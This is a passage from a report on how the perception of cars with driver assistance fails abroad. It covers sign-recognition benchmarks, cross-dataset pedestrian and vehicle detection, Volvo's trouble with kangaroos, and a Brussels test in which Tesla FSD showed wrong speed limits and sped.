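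All the models also choose from the same list of 454 classes, which was drawn up with knowledge of the target countries' signs. If a sign exists in only one country, removing that country from the training data removes every example of the sign, but its name stays on the list. In the supplement to the TS-1M paper, Zhao and colleagues explain that they matched the target's labels to the 454 classes, but they don't say whether they kept such signs in the test.

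If the benchmark includes signs that are missing from the training images, ResNet50 had almost no chance of reading them correctly, because it learns a class only from labelled images. CLIP could still match the picture to the name of the class, so these signs might explain part of its lead. If the benchmark excludes them, it doesn't cover entirely new signs, which are among the hardest cases for a car abroad. Either way, every sign in the benchmark belongs to a class already on the list, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise that a sign is unknown.

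Average accuracy can also hide failures on rare signs, because common signs supply most of the test images. ResNet50 read 92.6% of the images in the main test correctly, but its average was 86.3% when every class counted equally. On classes with fewer than 40 test images, it reached 83.8%, compared with 92.9% for CLIP. These figures come from the test without a holdout, so they don't measure the effect of a new country. But they suggest that a good average abroad could hide poor accuracy on a few local signs, as happened with the truck and motorcycle bans in the Austrian-German experiment.

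The models in a car may have been trained on less varied data than those in TS-1M, which learned from collections across several continents. A loss of two or three points is plausible for a manufacturer with similarly broad data, but a model trained on a single country could lose far more, as Maletzky and colleagues' models did on an unfamiliar design. Computing power may also be a limit. CLIP has about six times as many weights as ResNet50 and needs roughly ten times as many calculations per image. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it processed 294 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. That is fast enough for a car's camera, but a car's computer is usually less powerful and has to run many other functions too.

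## Are pedestrians and other road users also missed more often?

Pedestrians belong to the same class in every country, whereas a sign may have no counterpart abroad. Of the four shifts, the main one for people is therefore a change in appearance. Clothing varies with climate and custom. Crowds, market stalls and parked cars hide more of a person in some cities than in others, and the light differs between a northern winter and the tropics. People also appear from a higher angle in images from a lorry's camera than in those from a small car's, which is mounted at about chest height.

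Image collections seldom record such differences because their labels usually give only a rectangle and a word such as "pedestrian". *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) adapts software that compares two sets of images and describes the difference in words. Given images of pedestrians from two cities, the software might report that people in one city wear hats more often. A manufacturer would then know how the pedestrians differ, but not whether its detector misses more people as a result.

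### What counts as a miss

The miss rate is the share of people in the test images that the detector fails to find:

miss rate = people not found / all people in the images

As with signs, a more lenient setting finds more people but also produces more false detections. Researchers therefore measure the miss rate at nine settings, ranging from one false detection per hundred images to one per image. They combine the results into a log-average miss rate, which is their geometric mean; a lower rate is better. With only three settings and miss rates of 20%, 10% and 5%, it would be the cube root of 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 10%.

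Most published figures cover only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) reports that a detector called APD had a log-average miss rate of 5.8% for people at least 90% visible and 46.6% for those less than 65% visible. Crowding alone can therefore raise the overall miss rate, even where people look like those in the training data. For example, a detector that misses 6% of visible people and 47% of mostly hidden ones would miss about 10% overall in a city where one person in ten is mostly hidden, and 18% where three in ten are.

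*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detectors and found that hiding a pedestrian's lower body reduced detection 1.73 times as much as hiding the upper body. People seen from the side, as a driver sees someone crossing the road, were the most likely to be missed.

A missed person can be a harder error to detect than a misread sign. The system usually gives an unfamiliar sign the wrong label, which the driver may notice on the dashboard. If it mistakes a person for background, the display shows nothing and no warning sounds. The software can check a speed limit against a map, but it can't check for people this way because maps don't record where they are.

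False detections are dangerous too, because a car that brakes for nobody may be hit from behind. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) write in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* that finding about 90% of people is acceptable for driver assistance if there are practically no false alarms. The benchmarks allow far more false alarms. Even the strictest of the nine settings would allow one every five seconds at 20 images a second, the rate of the camera used for the dataset. A car on sale has to filter these out, for instance by tracking objects across images, so benchmark miss rates don't show how many people it would miss. They are more useful for comparing detectors and training data.

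### From Los Angeles to Germany and back

In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020), Hasan, Liao and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of images and tested them on others. The Caltech collection comes from ten hours of driving in Los Angeles. CityPersons covers 27 cities, nearly all of them German, and EuroCity Persons covers 31 cities in 12 European countries. The team also used two broader collections, CrowdHuman (images from the web) and Wider Pedestrian (surveillance and street images). The table gives log-average miss rates for Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose object detector.

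| Trained on | Tested on Caltech | Tested on CityPersons | Tested on EuroCity Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 6.2% | 36.5% | not reported |
| CityPersons | 8.8% | 11.2% | 17.4% |
| EuroCity Persons | 8.1% | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| CrowdHuman | 3.4% | 15.1% | 17.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian | 3.2% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 2.5% | 9.7% | not reported |

On the German CityPersons images, the detector trained on the Caltech images from Los Angeles had more than three times the miss rate of the locally trained one. The detector trained on CityPersons had a miss rate of 8.8% on the Caltech images, compared with 6.2% for the one trained on Caltech. The difference between German and Californian streets is the same in both tests, so it can't explain why the Caltech-trained detector did so much worse abroad. Hasan and colleagues blame the Caltech data, which contain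 only about 1,300 different people and average fewer than one person per image. The Caltech images also have a much lower resolution.

In the Caltech column, the locally trained detector is too weak to be a useful baseline. Two detectors trained on other collections had about half its miss rate, and the best result came from training on Wider Pedestrian and then on EuroCity Persons.

A manufacturer that compares detectors only on roads like those they trained on can also choose the wrong one for use abroad. BGCNet, a detector designed for pedestrians, had a miss rate of 4.1% on Caltech after training there, compared with 6.2% for Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose detector. When both had trained on CityPersons instead, BGCNet's miss rate on Caltech was 10.2% and Cascade R-CNN's was 8.8%. Hasan and colleagues think that designers had tuned specialised detectors too closely to particular benchmarks,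 for example in the shapes of the rectangles in which they look for pedestrians. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), also concluded that general-purpose detectors usually transfer better.

Some of the largest losses in accuracy occur within one country. Braun and colleagues trained another detector, Faster R-CNN, on KITTI, a dataset from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, and tested it on CityPersons. Its miss rate was 57.7%, compared with 17.2% for the same type of detector trained on CityPersons. Both datasets are mainly German, so most of that loss must come from differences other than country, such as the camera, the labels, and the number and variety of people.

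Labelling rules matter because a detection counts only if its rectangle overlaps the labelled one enough. All the rectangles in CityPersons have the same proportions, while those in EuroCity Persons fit each person individually. A detector trained under one rule can therefore find a person and still be scored as missing them under the other. Braun and colleagues' Faster R-CNN had a miss rate of 22.5% on CityPersons after training on EuroCity Persons, five points higher than after training on CityPersons' own images. Two years later, Hasan and colleagues' Cascade R-CNN showed no loss of accuracy between the same two collections. The teams used different detectors and slightly different test settings, so neither result establishes a fixed loss from moving between the collections.

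### The same camera in two parts of Europe

To separate the effect of region from the effects of camera and labelling, Braun and colleagues divided some of their own images, all taken with the same kind of camera and labelled under the same rules, into two groups. One came from seven cities in Germany and Switzerland, the other from Bratislava, Budapest, Ljubljana, Prague and Zagreb. They matched the groups for season, weather, time of day and number of people, and gave each training set 15,000 pedestrians. They repeated the experiment with 20 different splits into training and test images.

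| Trained on | Tested on western cities | Tested on eastern cities |
|---|---|---|
| Western cities | 12.8% | 11.2% |
| Eastern cities | 14.5% | 9.2% |
| Both | 12.4% | 9.8% |

Detectors trained on data from the other region had a miss rate 1.7 percentage points higher in the west and 2.0 points higher in the east than locally trained detectors. This means they missed about 13% more people in the west and 22% more in the east. The differences were small but consistent, and chance alone would produce such a pattern less than 1% of the time. Training on both regions removed the increase in the west and most of it in the east, although the combined training set may also have been larger.

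Comparing only home and foreign results would have hidden this effect, because the eastern images were easier. The western-trained detector did better on them than on western images, 11.2% against 12.8%.

Lighting and labelling errors both affected the miss rate more than region did. A detector trained on daytime images missed 33.4% of people at night, compared with 18.6% for one trained at night. Adding false pedestrian labels equal to 10% of the real ones, in places that an early detector had mistaken for people, raised the miss rate by 3.3 points. A car maker expanding into a country with long winter nights might therefore gain more from night images than from local daytime ones.

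The experiment compares neighbouring parts of Europe, where clothing and streets are fairly similar, so the loss could be larger in Lagos or Mumbai. The experiment also uses a detector from 2018, and a current one might lose less. Countries may not be the right unit of comparison either. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper that introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, reports a pronounced gap in 3D detection within the United States, between San Francisco and the suburban areas around Phoenix and Mountain View.

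More recent tests still don't separate the effect of place from other causes. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, tried to remove differences in labels by converting each predicted class to the closest class in the test collection. Scores rose consistently but only modestly, and the worst losses remained. Labels therefore explain only part of the problem, and the rest combines the effects of camera, weather, type of scene and place. *Descriptor* (2026) tested person detection in ordinary and infrared images. Detectors trained on one of the largest collections transferred poorly to the others, and infrared images generally gave better results.

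Researchers are also designing tests of how models trained in one country perform in another. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) sets out a test that trains models only on Chinese roads, then evaluates them on roads in Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and other countries. Another of its tests trains models in countries that drive on the right and evaluates them in countries that drive on the left. *UniD-Shift* (2026) trains on American scenes and tests on scenes from Singapore. However, *ScenePilot-4K* evaluates vision-language models and *UniD-Shift* assigns a class to each part of a scene, so neither measures how many pedestrians a detector misses.

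No published study has isolated the country's effect on how often a car on sale misses pedestrians. That would require testing the same car with the same software in two countries, with people equally visible in both, and access to what the camera detected. The car's behaviour is not enough, because it may slow down for another reason or rely on a different sensor. The Belgian finding that Tesla's system was cautious around pedestrians is therefore weak evidence of its miss rate.

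### German boxes around American cars

Vehicles differ more between countries than people do, at least in size. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), detectors worked with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and records the surroundings as points in space. The detector places a three-dimensional box around each car. The test counts the box as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box exceeds 0.7:

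intersection over union = volume shared by both boxes / total volume they cover together

A detector trained on KITTI's German scenes scored an average precision (AP) of 0.123 on Waymo's American scenes, whereas one trained on the American scenes scored 0.679. AP is essentially the area under the precision-recall curve, the same measure used for the American signs, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most of the difference came from the size of the boxes. The average car in KITTI is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high. In Waymo's data, the figures are 4.80, 2.11 and 1.79 metres. If the detector puts a box of average German size exactly in the middle of an average American car, the intersection over union is only 0.53, because the smaller box has a volume of 9.6 cubic metres and the larger one 18.1. The test then counts the car as missed, even though its position is right.

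Wang and colleagues checked this by giving each detected car its true size while leaving the box's position and direction unchanged. The score on Waymo rose to 0.630, close to that of the locally trained detector. They also tested detectors trained on each collection on KITTI and relaxed the overlap requirement. When the required overlap was below about 0.4, the American-trained detectors did as well as the German-trained one, which showed that they were finding the cars but drawing the boxes badly.

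The simplest correction would be to add the average size difference to every box the detector produces. This hardly helped, because the detector already adjusts its boxes slightly when it sees a larger car, and the addition could then make them too big. The team's more successful method changes the training data instead:

1. Subtract the average German car size from the average American one.
2. Enlarge each labelled box in the German scenes by that difference.
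3. Stretch the LiDAR points inside each box to match.
4. Fine-tune the detector on the altered German scenes.

| Change to the German-trained detector | AP on Waymo |
|---|---|
| None | 0.123 |
| Size difference added to its boxes | 0.131 |
| Fine-tuning on German scenes with resized cars | 0.494 |
| Fine-tuning on ten labelled American scenes | 0.553 |
| For comparison, training on Waymo | 0.679 |

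Resizing the cars recovered two thirds of the loss without a single labelled American scene. Ten labelled scenes did slightly better.

Labelling rules explain some of the size difference, since Waymo labels all kinds of vehicles as cars, but they can't explain all of it. Wang and colleagues also used sales figures, which put the average new car at 5.15 metres in the United States and 4.40 in Germany. That 75-centimetre difference is close to the 78 centimetres they found between KITTI and the other collections. Correcting the German scenes with sales figures improved the results considerably, though slightly less than using measurements from the test collections. A manufacturer could therefore use sales figures to make a useful first correction before sending a car to record local roads.

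These figures don't transfer directly to a camera, which has no laser measurements. A single camera can, however, estimate distance from an object's assumed height:

distance = focal length in pixels × real height / height in the image in pixels

If the software assumes the average KITTI height of 1.53 metres, a 1.79-metre-high car 50 metres away appears to be 43 metres away. If it assumes 1.79 metres instead, a 1.53-metre-high German car 50 metres away appears to be 58 metres away. The second error is more dangerous because the system may brake later. Real systems can also use radar or the car's position on the road, so the actual error may be smaller.

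Wang and colleagues found that pedestrians' dimensions varied less between the collections, so they expected the size correction to help less with pedestrians. They did not test this.

### Auto-rickshaws, cows and kangaroos

Indian roads have vehicles that many training datasets lack, as well as familiar vehicles in unfamiliar arrangements. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) describes roads with less clearly marked lanes, more varied vehicles and looser observance of traffic rules than those in commonly used datasets. *IDD-3D* (Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2022) adds that the types, numbers and positions of objects vary widely. *On Generalizing Detection Models for Unconstrained Environments* (2019) adapted a detector from an American dataset with 12 object classes to Varma and colleagues' Indian images, which had 15.

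*The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) sorts vehicles in traffic images from Bengaluru, India, into 14 classes, including the three-wheeled auto-rickshaw. On cars, buses and trucks alone, a detector trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, had an average precision of 0.40, while the best detector trained on the Bengaluru images reached 0.67. The detector without local training did much worse even on these familiar vehicles. But the Bengaluru images come from fixed traffic cameras, and COCO isn't a driving collection, so part of the difference comes from the change of viewpoint.

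The comparison leaves out auto-rickshaws because COCO has no class for them. A detector may label one as a car or a truck, which could still be enough for the driver assistance system to brake. It would be worse if the detector treated the auto-rickshaw as background. Training can encourage this if the images contain unlabelled auto-rickshaws. Braun and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect with pedestrians. After they deleted a quarter of the labels, the miss rate rose from 9.4% to 11.7%, probably because the detector was trained to treat the unlabelled people as background.

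Public images from India at least make it possible to measure the loss there. The street-scene collections surveyed in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) included no images from Africa, South America or Central Asia, and few of rural roads. A good average result across these collections is therefore little evidence of how well detection works in those regions or on rural roads.

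Animals are a similar problem, because a detector for one species may not recognise another. *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that animals roam freely on Indian roads and that one earlier system detected only cows, with an accuracy of 82.5%. Suitable training images were hard to find for *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019), a project in the Canadian province of Alberta. The bears and horses in COCO are seldom the Canadian varieties and often appear against the wrong background. The larger ImageNet collection has many of the right animals but doesn't mark where they are in the picture, so someone would have to draw rectangles around them by hand.

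The best-known case is Volvo's trouble with kangaroos. Volvo had developed its animal detection in Sweden, where drivers hit a moose about 20 times a day, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that in local tests a kangaroo in the air "actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Volvo’s self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia’s kangaroo*, 2017).

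The Drive explains that the system judged an animal's distance from where it appeared to be standing. This works for a moose, whose feet stay near the ground. Suppose the camera is 1.3 metres above the road and a kangaroo 30 metres away has jumped half a metre off the ground. The line from the camera past the kangaroo's feet reaches the road at 30 × 1.3 / (1.3 − 0.5), or about 49 metres, so the software would place the animal about 19 metres too far away. More photographs of kangaroos wouldn't correct this error if the software still assumed that every animal stands on the road.

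Some headlines went further than Pickett's statement. TimesLIVE's *Driverless test cars in Australia unable to detect kangaroos* (2017) suggests that the cars failed to see the animals, but Pickett said that they misjudged the distance. The reports cover a system being tested in 2017 and give no error rate, so they don't show how often Volvo's cars misjudged kangaroos or whether the cars it sells today still do.

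## What has gone wrong on public roads?

When a driver reports that a car misread a sign, nobody outside the manufacturer can see what the camera detected. Witnesses can see only the road, the dashboard and the car's movements. These can still show roughly where the software failed, because the steps between detecting a sign and setting the car's speed tend to fail in different ways.

| What an observer sees | Link that probably failed |
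|---|---|
| The display keeps the old limit after the car passes a sign | Seeing the sign |
| A wrong number or a wrong sign appears as the car passes | Naming the sign |
| The right sign appears, but the car applies it at the wrong time or ignores a duty that comes with it | Knowing the local rule |
| The right limit appears, then changes although there is no new sign | Combining the reading with a map or a general limit |

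The table is only a guide. For example, a limit may also disappear too early because the software lacks information about how long the sign applies.

### A Tesla in Brussels

The best-documented case comes from Brussels, where a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in July 2026. The system steers, changes lanes and controls the speed, but it counts as driver assistance because the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Tesla has since agreed to call the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

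The group Johanna.be published a summary of its test results, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), on 24 September. *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*, from the Czech car website Auto.cz, describes the method most fully. The testers drove one new Model 3 for about 400 kilometres. They concentrated on 29 stretches of road in the Brussels region with a 30 km/h limit and drove some of them several times, for a total of 59 passes.

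The testers set FSD to its Standard mode and switched off a speed setting called Contextual Max Speed. They also set Speed Offset, which lets the car exceed the limit by a chosen percentage, to zero. They had therefore not asked the car to speed. They also tested 12 residential zones, known in Belgium by the Dutch word woonerf, where the limit is 20 km/h.

| Streets tested | Places where the car exceeded the limit | Average top speed at those places |
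|---|---|---|
| All stretches with a 30 km/h limit | 16 of 29 (55%) | 44 km/h |
| Clearly marked 30 km/h zones with free-flowing traffic | 59% | nearly 46 km/h |
| Residential zones with a 20 km/h limit | 5 of 12 (42%) | about 26 km/h |

News reports and the group's own summary call the 44 km/h an average speed. According to Auto.cz, it is the average of the highest speeds the car reached on each of the 16 stretches where it sped, so the car may have driven that fast for only a few seconds.

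The 55% is also a share of road stretches, not of passes. If one fast pass was enough for a stretch to count, the car may have sped on as few as 16 of the 59 passes, or 27%. The true figure is probably higher, because software that mishandles a particular street would tend to do so on every pass.

The display showed an incorrect limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches, or roughly 26 of the 29. The car sped on only 16, so it must have stayed within the limit on at least ten stretches where the display was wrong. Slower vehicles, traffic lights or narrow streets may have slowed it down. A trip without speeding therefore doesn't prove that the software had the right limit.

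### The right sign, then the wrong limit

Claims Journal published Reuters' report on the test as *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). In many cases, the group saw the car read the sign correctly and then apply a different limit, although the headline suggests that the camera confused one number with another. As the car passed the sign, the screen briefly showed 30, the limit it had just read. It then showed 50 as the limit in force, and the car chose its speed accordingly.

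The Dutch car website Autoblog.nl reports in *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* that the change came a few seconds later, without a new sign. In these cases, the software found the sign and read it correctly, but then selected the wrong limit for the road.

The group also drove a Citroën C3 with a conventional sign-recognition system on the same stretches. Autoblog.nl reports that the system read every sign correctly and always showed 30, so the signs were clear enough for an ordinary camera system. This doesn't show that the Citroën's software is better in general, because a system that keeps the last number it read will do well in a 30 zone but may keep an ordinary limit too long where the law ends it at an intersection.

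The car's top speeds also fit this account. They averaged 44 to 46 km/h, as expected if the car aimed for 50 on short city streets but often had to slow down before reaching it. A car that ignored speed limits altogether would probably have exceeded 50 more often, although a few passes could still have been much faster than the average.

### Zone rules or map data?

One possible cause is that the software treats a zone sign as an ordinary speed limit sign and drops the 30 km/h limit at the first intersection. At that speed a car covers about eight metres a second, so in a dense city it could reach a side street within a few seconds.

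That mistake alone wouldn't produce a limit of 50 km/h. According to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*, the region's general limit is 30 km/h, and only certain major roads have limits of 50 or 70. Even if the sign's limit had ended at the intersection, the limit on most streets would still have been 30. The software would also have had to fall back wrongly on 50, the usual limit in towns elsewhere in Europe.

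Wrong map data would explain the change more simply. If the map lists a street's limit as 50, and the software switches from the camera's reading to the map's limit a few seconds after the sign, the display would change just as the group described, with or without an intersection. A map made before the region adopted 30 as the general rule would list 50 for many of its streets. However, the map would have to be wrong on nearly every stretch the group tested, which is more likely if it uses one standard limit for all town streets than if it records each street's limit separately.

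A wrong general limit, from either the map or the software's own rules, is therefore the most plausible cause, but it doesn't explain every error. In two thirds of the residential zones, the display showed a limit above 20, usually 30 or 50. A fixed assumption of 50 can't account for the 30s, which may have carried over from a surrounding 30 zone.

Tesla may also have designed the car to exceed the posted limit in some situations. In June, the Czech transport ministry drew attention to a function that can match the car's maximum speed to the surrounding traffic when the software has low confidence in the limit it has recognised. That could happen when the camera and map disagree. *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that Sweden's Transport Administration also asked the European Union to reject FSD unless Tesla disabled a speed-related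 feature.

Matching the speed of surrounding traffic could explain some of the speeding, but not why the screen showed 50 km/h as the legal limit. It also doesn't fit well with the results for free-flowing traffic, where no vehicles ahead or red lights held the car back. The car sped slightly more often there, and reached slightly higher top speeds, than on the 30 km/h stretches as a whole.

A tester could distinguish between these explanations by noting where the display changes. If the software misapplies the zone rule, the display should keep showing 30 until the first intersection, however far away that is. If the map data override the camera reading, the display should change even on a long street without side roads. Inspecting the map data in the car would be quicker, but only Tesla can provide that data.

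### Streets where the sign gives no number

The cycle streets are a clearer example of the car breaking a local rule. Cars may use a Belgian cycle street, but they must keep to 30 km/h and may not overtake cyclists. The sign shows neither rule in words or numbers, so drivers have to know them. FSD did not display the correct limit on any of the six cycle streets the group tested. It also tried several times to overtake cyclists, and the supervising driver had to stop some of these attempts.

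The car had evidently detected the cyclists, because it was trying to steer around them, so more photographs of cyclists would not correct the error. Overtaking would have been legal on most other streets. The software needs a class for the cycle-street sign, and it has to connect that class with both rules and keep applying them until the street ends.

The group's report, which Landymore quotes, concludes that FSD neither recognises cycle streets nor responds to them properly. The improper response is better established than the failure to recognise them, because a driver couldn't tell whether the software has no class for the sign or recognises it but has no rule for it.

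The group also found that FSD was generally cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often let them go first. This is consistent with the overtaking attempts, because giving way at a crossing is much the same task in Belgium as in the Netherlands or the United States, whereas the ban on overtaking in cycle streets comes from Belgian law.

Belgian authorities had tested the system before they approved it. *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla completed 5,000 kilometres on Belgian roads, more than 12 times the distance the group drove. According to Belga News Agency, the Flemish mobility minister said Belgium could shorten its test because it had all the data from the Dutch approval. She considered the shorter test enough to assess how Belgian roads and traffic rules differ from Dutch ones.

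The group's results cast some doubt on that view, but they don't prove that the official testers overlooked the problem. The testers may have seen the same errors and accepted them because a driver supervises the car. The OECD's *Tesla FSD Approved in Flanders Despite Safety Warnings and Incident* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes rule violations and an accident connected with the Flemish approval. Its summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence until a first-hand report confirms it.

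### How the authorities and Tesla responded

Xavier Lesenne, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, did not dispute the group's findings in a reply to Reuters carried by Claims Journal. He called FSD "a learning system" that processes new information and adapts over time. He said the driver remains fully responsible and must step in when the system makes an error or misapplies a traffic rule.

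Both parts of the reply have a weakness. More driving in Brussels helps only if it gives Tesla the right corrections. A recording of a car overtaking a cyclist doesn't show that the manoeuvre was illegal, so someone has to supply the rule. A supervising driver must know the right speed to catch a wrong one, and here the screen was showing the wrong one. A resident of Brussels will probably notice, but a visitor who missed the sign may trust the display.

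The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved FSD in April, said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. It added that conclusions about a vehicle system require a thorough evaluation of all relevant information. Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions.

Tesla had published its own figures earlier in September, which according to Auto.cz cover more than 100 million kilometres in five European countries. Tesla says cars with FSD switched on had 4.1 times fewer collisions than Teslas with a person driving, and that FSD adapts to the surrounding traffic and does not speed excessively.

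Tesla's statement and the group's results can both be true. If most drivers in a 30 zone go at 44 km/h, a car that matches them keeps pace with traffic but breaks the law. The size of Tesla's dataset doesn't rule out such speeding. If 1% of the 100 million kilometres were in 30 zones, FSD could have sped on that entire million without noticeably changing an average over all roads. A breakdown by speed limit, with the displayed limit beside the legal one, would show much more clearly whether FSD obeys the limits.

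The collision figure also depends on when drivers choose to use FSD. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of the company's safety evidence, separates results by class of road and by whether FSD or a person was driving. But Tesla acknowledges there that its fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. The September figure may have the same limitation. If people switch FSD off in heavy traffic or at a confusing junction, the manually driven kilometres will include more of the dangerous ones.

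Regulators in Germany, France and Sweden have objected that Tesla's safety data reflect American roads and traffic laws, according to newmobility.news. The September figures are European, which meets part of that objection, but they still come only from Tesla.

### How much a test of 29 streets can show

The Belgian test lasted only 41 hours, from 17:00 on 20 July to 10:00 on 22 July, according to the Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. The group that ran the test used one car with one version of the software, in dry weather. It campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, and it chose the kinds of street that matter most to them.

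The small number of streets makes some of the results much less certain than others. If the 29 stretches were a random sample of the region's 30 km/h streets, the car could plausibly speed on anywhere from 38% to 72% of all such streets in the region. For the residential zones, the range is 19% to 68%. The estimate for wrong displays is more certain, because the car showed a wrong limit on 26 of the 29 stretches, which gives a range of 74% to 96%.

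These ranges allow for chance but not for how the group chose the streets. If it picked places where Tesla owners had already complained, the figures would be too high for Brussels as a whole. The figures also don't apply to other cities, especially if the errors come from a wrong general limit for this region. The same software might make far fewer mistakes in a town where the general limit is 50.

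The group's interest in the outcome matters less for the events it has shown on video than for its percentages. It has published annotated videos of the speeding and of an attempt to overtake a cyclist, so outsiders can check that these events took place, but they can't check the percentages from a few selected clips. Press accounts have also distorted some of the numbers. Landymore writes that the car drove through 90% of the zones at 50 km/h, but 50 was the limit shown on the screen, and the car exceeded 30 km/h on only 55% of the stretches.

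An independent laboratory could repeat the test cheaply, using only a Tesla, a camera pointed at the screen and a list of streets. Choosing the streets at random would remove the largest doubt about the percentages. Repeating the test after each software update would show whether the system improves over time, as the Flemish ministry expects.

### School zones, signboards and motorcycles

In Australia, FSD has also had trouble with rules that the number on a sign doesn't fully express. A University of Queensland article (2026) describes 100 days with a Tesla running the system. The car handled much of the driving smoothly but had difficulty with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones.

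A school-zone sign gives a speed limit that applies only at certain hours, and usually only on school days. To apply it, the software has to read the small text, check the time and consult a calendar of local school holidays, which a photograph of the sign doesn't contain. A car may therefore slow down unnecessarily on a Sunday even if the camera read the whole sign correctly.

The same article describes a small bridge where the car began to weave from side to side almost every time it approached. It attributes the weaving to road markings and layouts that people find easy to interpret. No sign was involved, but as with an unfamiliar sign design, the software kept making the same mistake, so driving over the bridge more often didn't help.

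Honda warns drivers about some of these problems in its online manual. The page *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* says the display may show a higher or lower limit than the real one. The causes it lists include supplementary signs about weather, time, vehicle type or school zones, and signs for a side road or exit that stand close to the car's lane. With side-road and exit signs, the camera reads the sign correctly but the software assigns it to the wrong road.

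The manual also warns that the system may show signs that don't exist, because a signboard or structure can resemble a traffic sign in colour or shape. In a popular story from Japan, Honda cars read the logo of a ramen restaurant chain as a no-entry sign. The manual's general warning makes the story more plausible but doesn't confirm that this logo caused the error. If the story is true, a Japanese manufacturer's system failed on Japanese roads.

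More seriously, FSD did not reliably detect motorcyclists in tests in the Netherlands, according to newmobility.news. This would be a failure of detection, an earlier step than the one that failed in Brussels. The website adds that this weakness matters more on European roads than on American ones. But the finding doesn't show that European motorcyclists look unfamiliar to the software, which might miss American ones just as often.

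### Errors abroad and errors at home

FSD has also reportedly sped in the United States, where Tesla developed it. Electrek's *Watch Tesla driver plea with police after FSD drove 64 mph* reports that police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla driving at 64 mph (103 km/h) where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). The police can vouch for the speed, but there is only the driver's word that FSD was in control.

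*Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (Electrek, 2026) describes a similar case from July 2026. FSD reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone less than two minutes after the journalist switched it on. The car was in Standard mode, as in the Belgian test. A police officer measured the speed by radar, so this case is stronger evidence than most drivers' reports.

It is unclear what failed in either case. The software may have missed the sign, taken a wrong limit from the map or followed a speed setting that allowed it to exceed the limit. But both cases are reasons not to attribute all 16 of the Brussels speeding cases to Belgium, since some might also have occurred on a comparable street in Colorado.

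The table sorts the main cases by the link that most likely failed, including two from earlier in the report.

| Case | Link that most likely failed | Foreign or also at home? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels: FSD reads 30, then shows 50 | Combining the reading with a map or a general limit | Probably local, if the cause is a wrong general limit | Test with videos, one car |
| Brussels: FSD tries to overtake in cycle streets | Knowing the local rule | Local, because the ban is Belgian | Same test, six streets |
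| Queensland: FSD has trouble with school-zone limits | Knowing when the sign applies | Partly local; other countries also have timed limits | One car over 100 days |
| Canadian Tesla shows a 50 mph sign as 30 in the United States | Probably converting the unit | Caused by crossing a border | One owner's forum post |
| Volvo misjudges the distance of jumping kangaroos | Estimating distance | Local, because of how the animal moves | Statement by the manufacturer |
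| Honda may display signs that don't exist | Telling signs from other objects | Possible in any country | Warning in the manual |
| Colorado: Tesla drives at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone | Unknown | At home | Police for the speed, the driver for the use of FSD |

None of these is a clear case of the error that benchmarks measure, in which the classifier gives a foreign sign the wrong name. Such errors may still be common on the road. A driver may not notice or report a wrong number on the dashboard, while an illegal overtaking attempt is hard to miss. Public cases therefore tend to involve systems that control the car, and they are weak evidence of how often each link fails.

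These cases show that perfect sign recognition would not be enough. In Brussels, a car read a 30 sign correctly, which would have earned full marks in a benchmark, but seconds later it displayed 50 and sped up.

To measure how much of the speeding is due to driving in a foreign country, testers would need to repeat the Brussels test on closely matched low-speed streets in an American city, with the same model, software and settings.

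## When does a wrong reading put people in danger?

A wrong reading becomes dangerous when the driver or the car acts on it. The table shows the effects of four errors in three kinds of driver-assistance function.

| Error | Display only | Warning | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit read too high | A driver who relies on the display may speed | No warning sounds when the driver speeds | The car may accelerate past the legal limit |
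| Limit read too low | The driver sees a wrong number and may ignore it | The car warns a driver who is obeying the law | The car slows or brakes for no reason, and the car behind may hit it |
| Stop or no-entry sign missed | The symbol doesn't appear | The driver gets no warning | A system that steers through junctions may cross without stopping or enter a road the wrong way |
| Sign or person detected where there is none | A wrong symbol appears | A false alarm distracts the driver | The car may brake for nothing |

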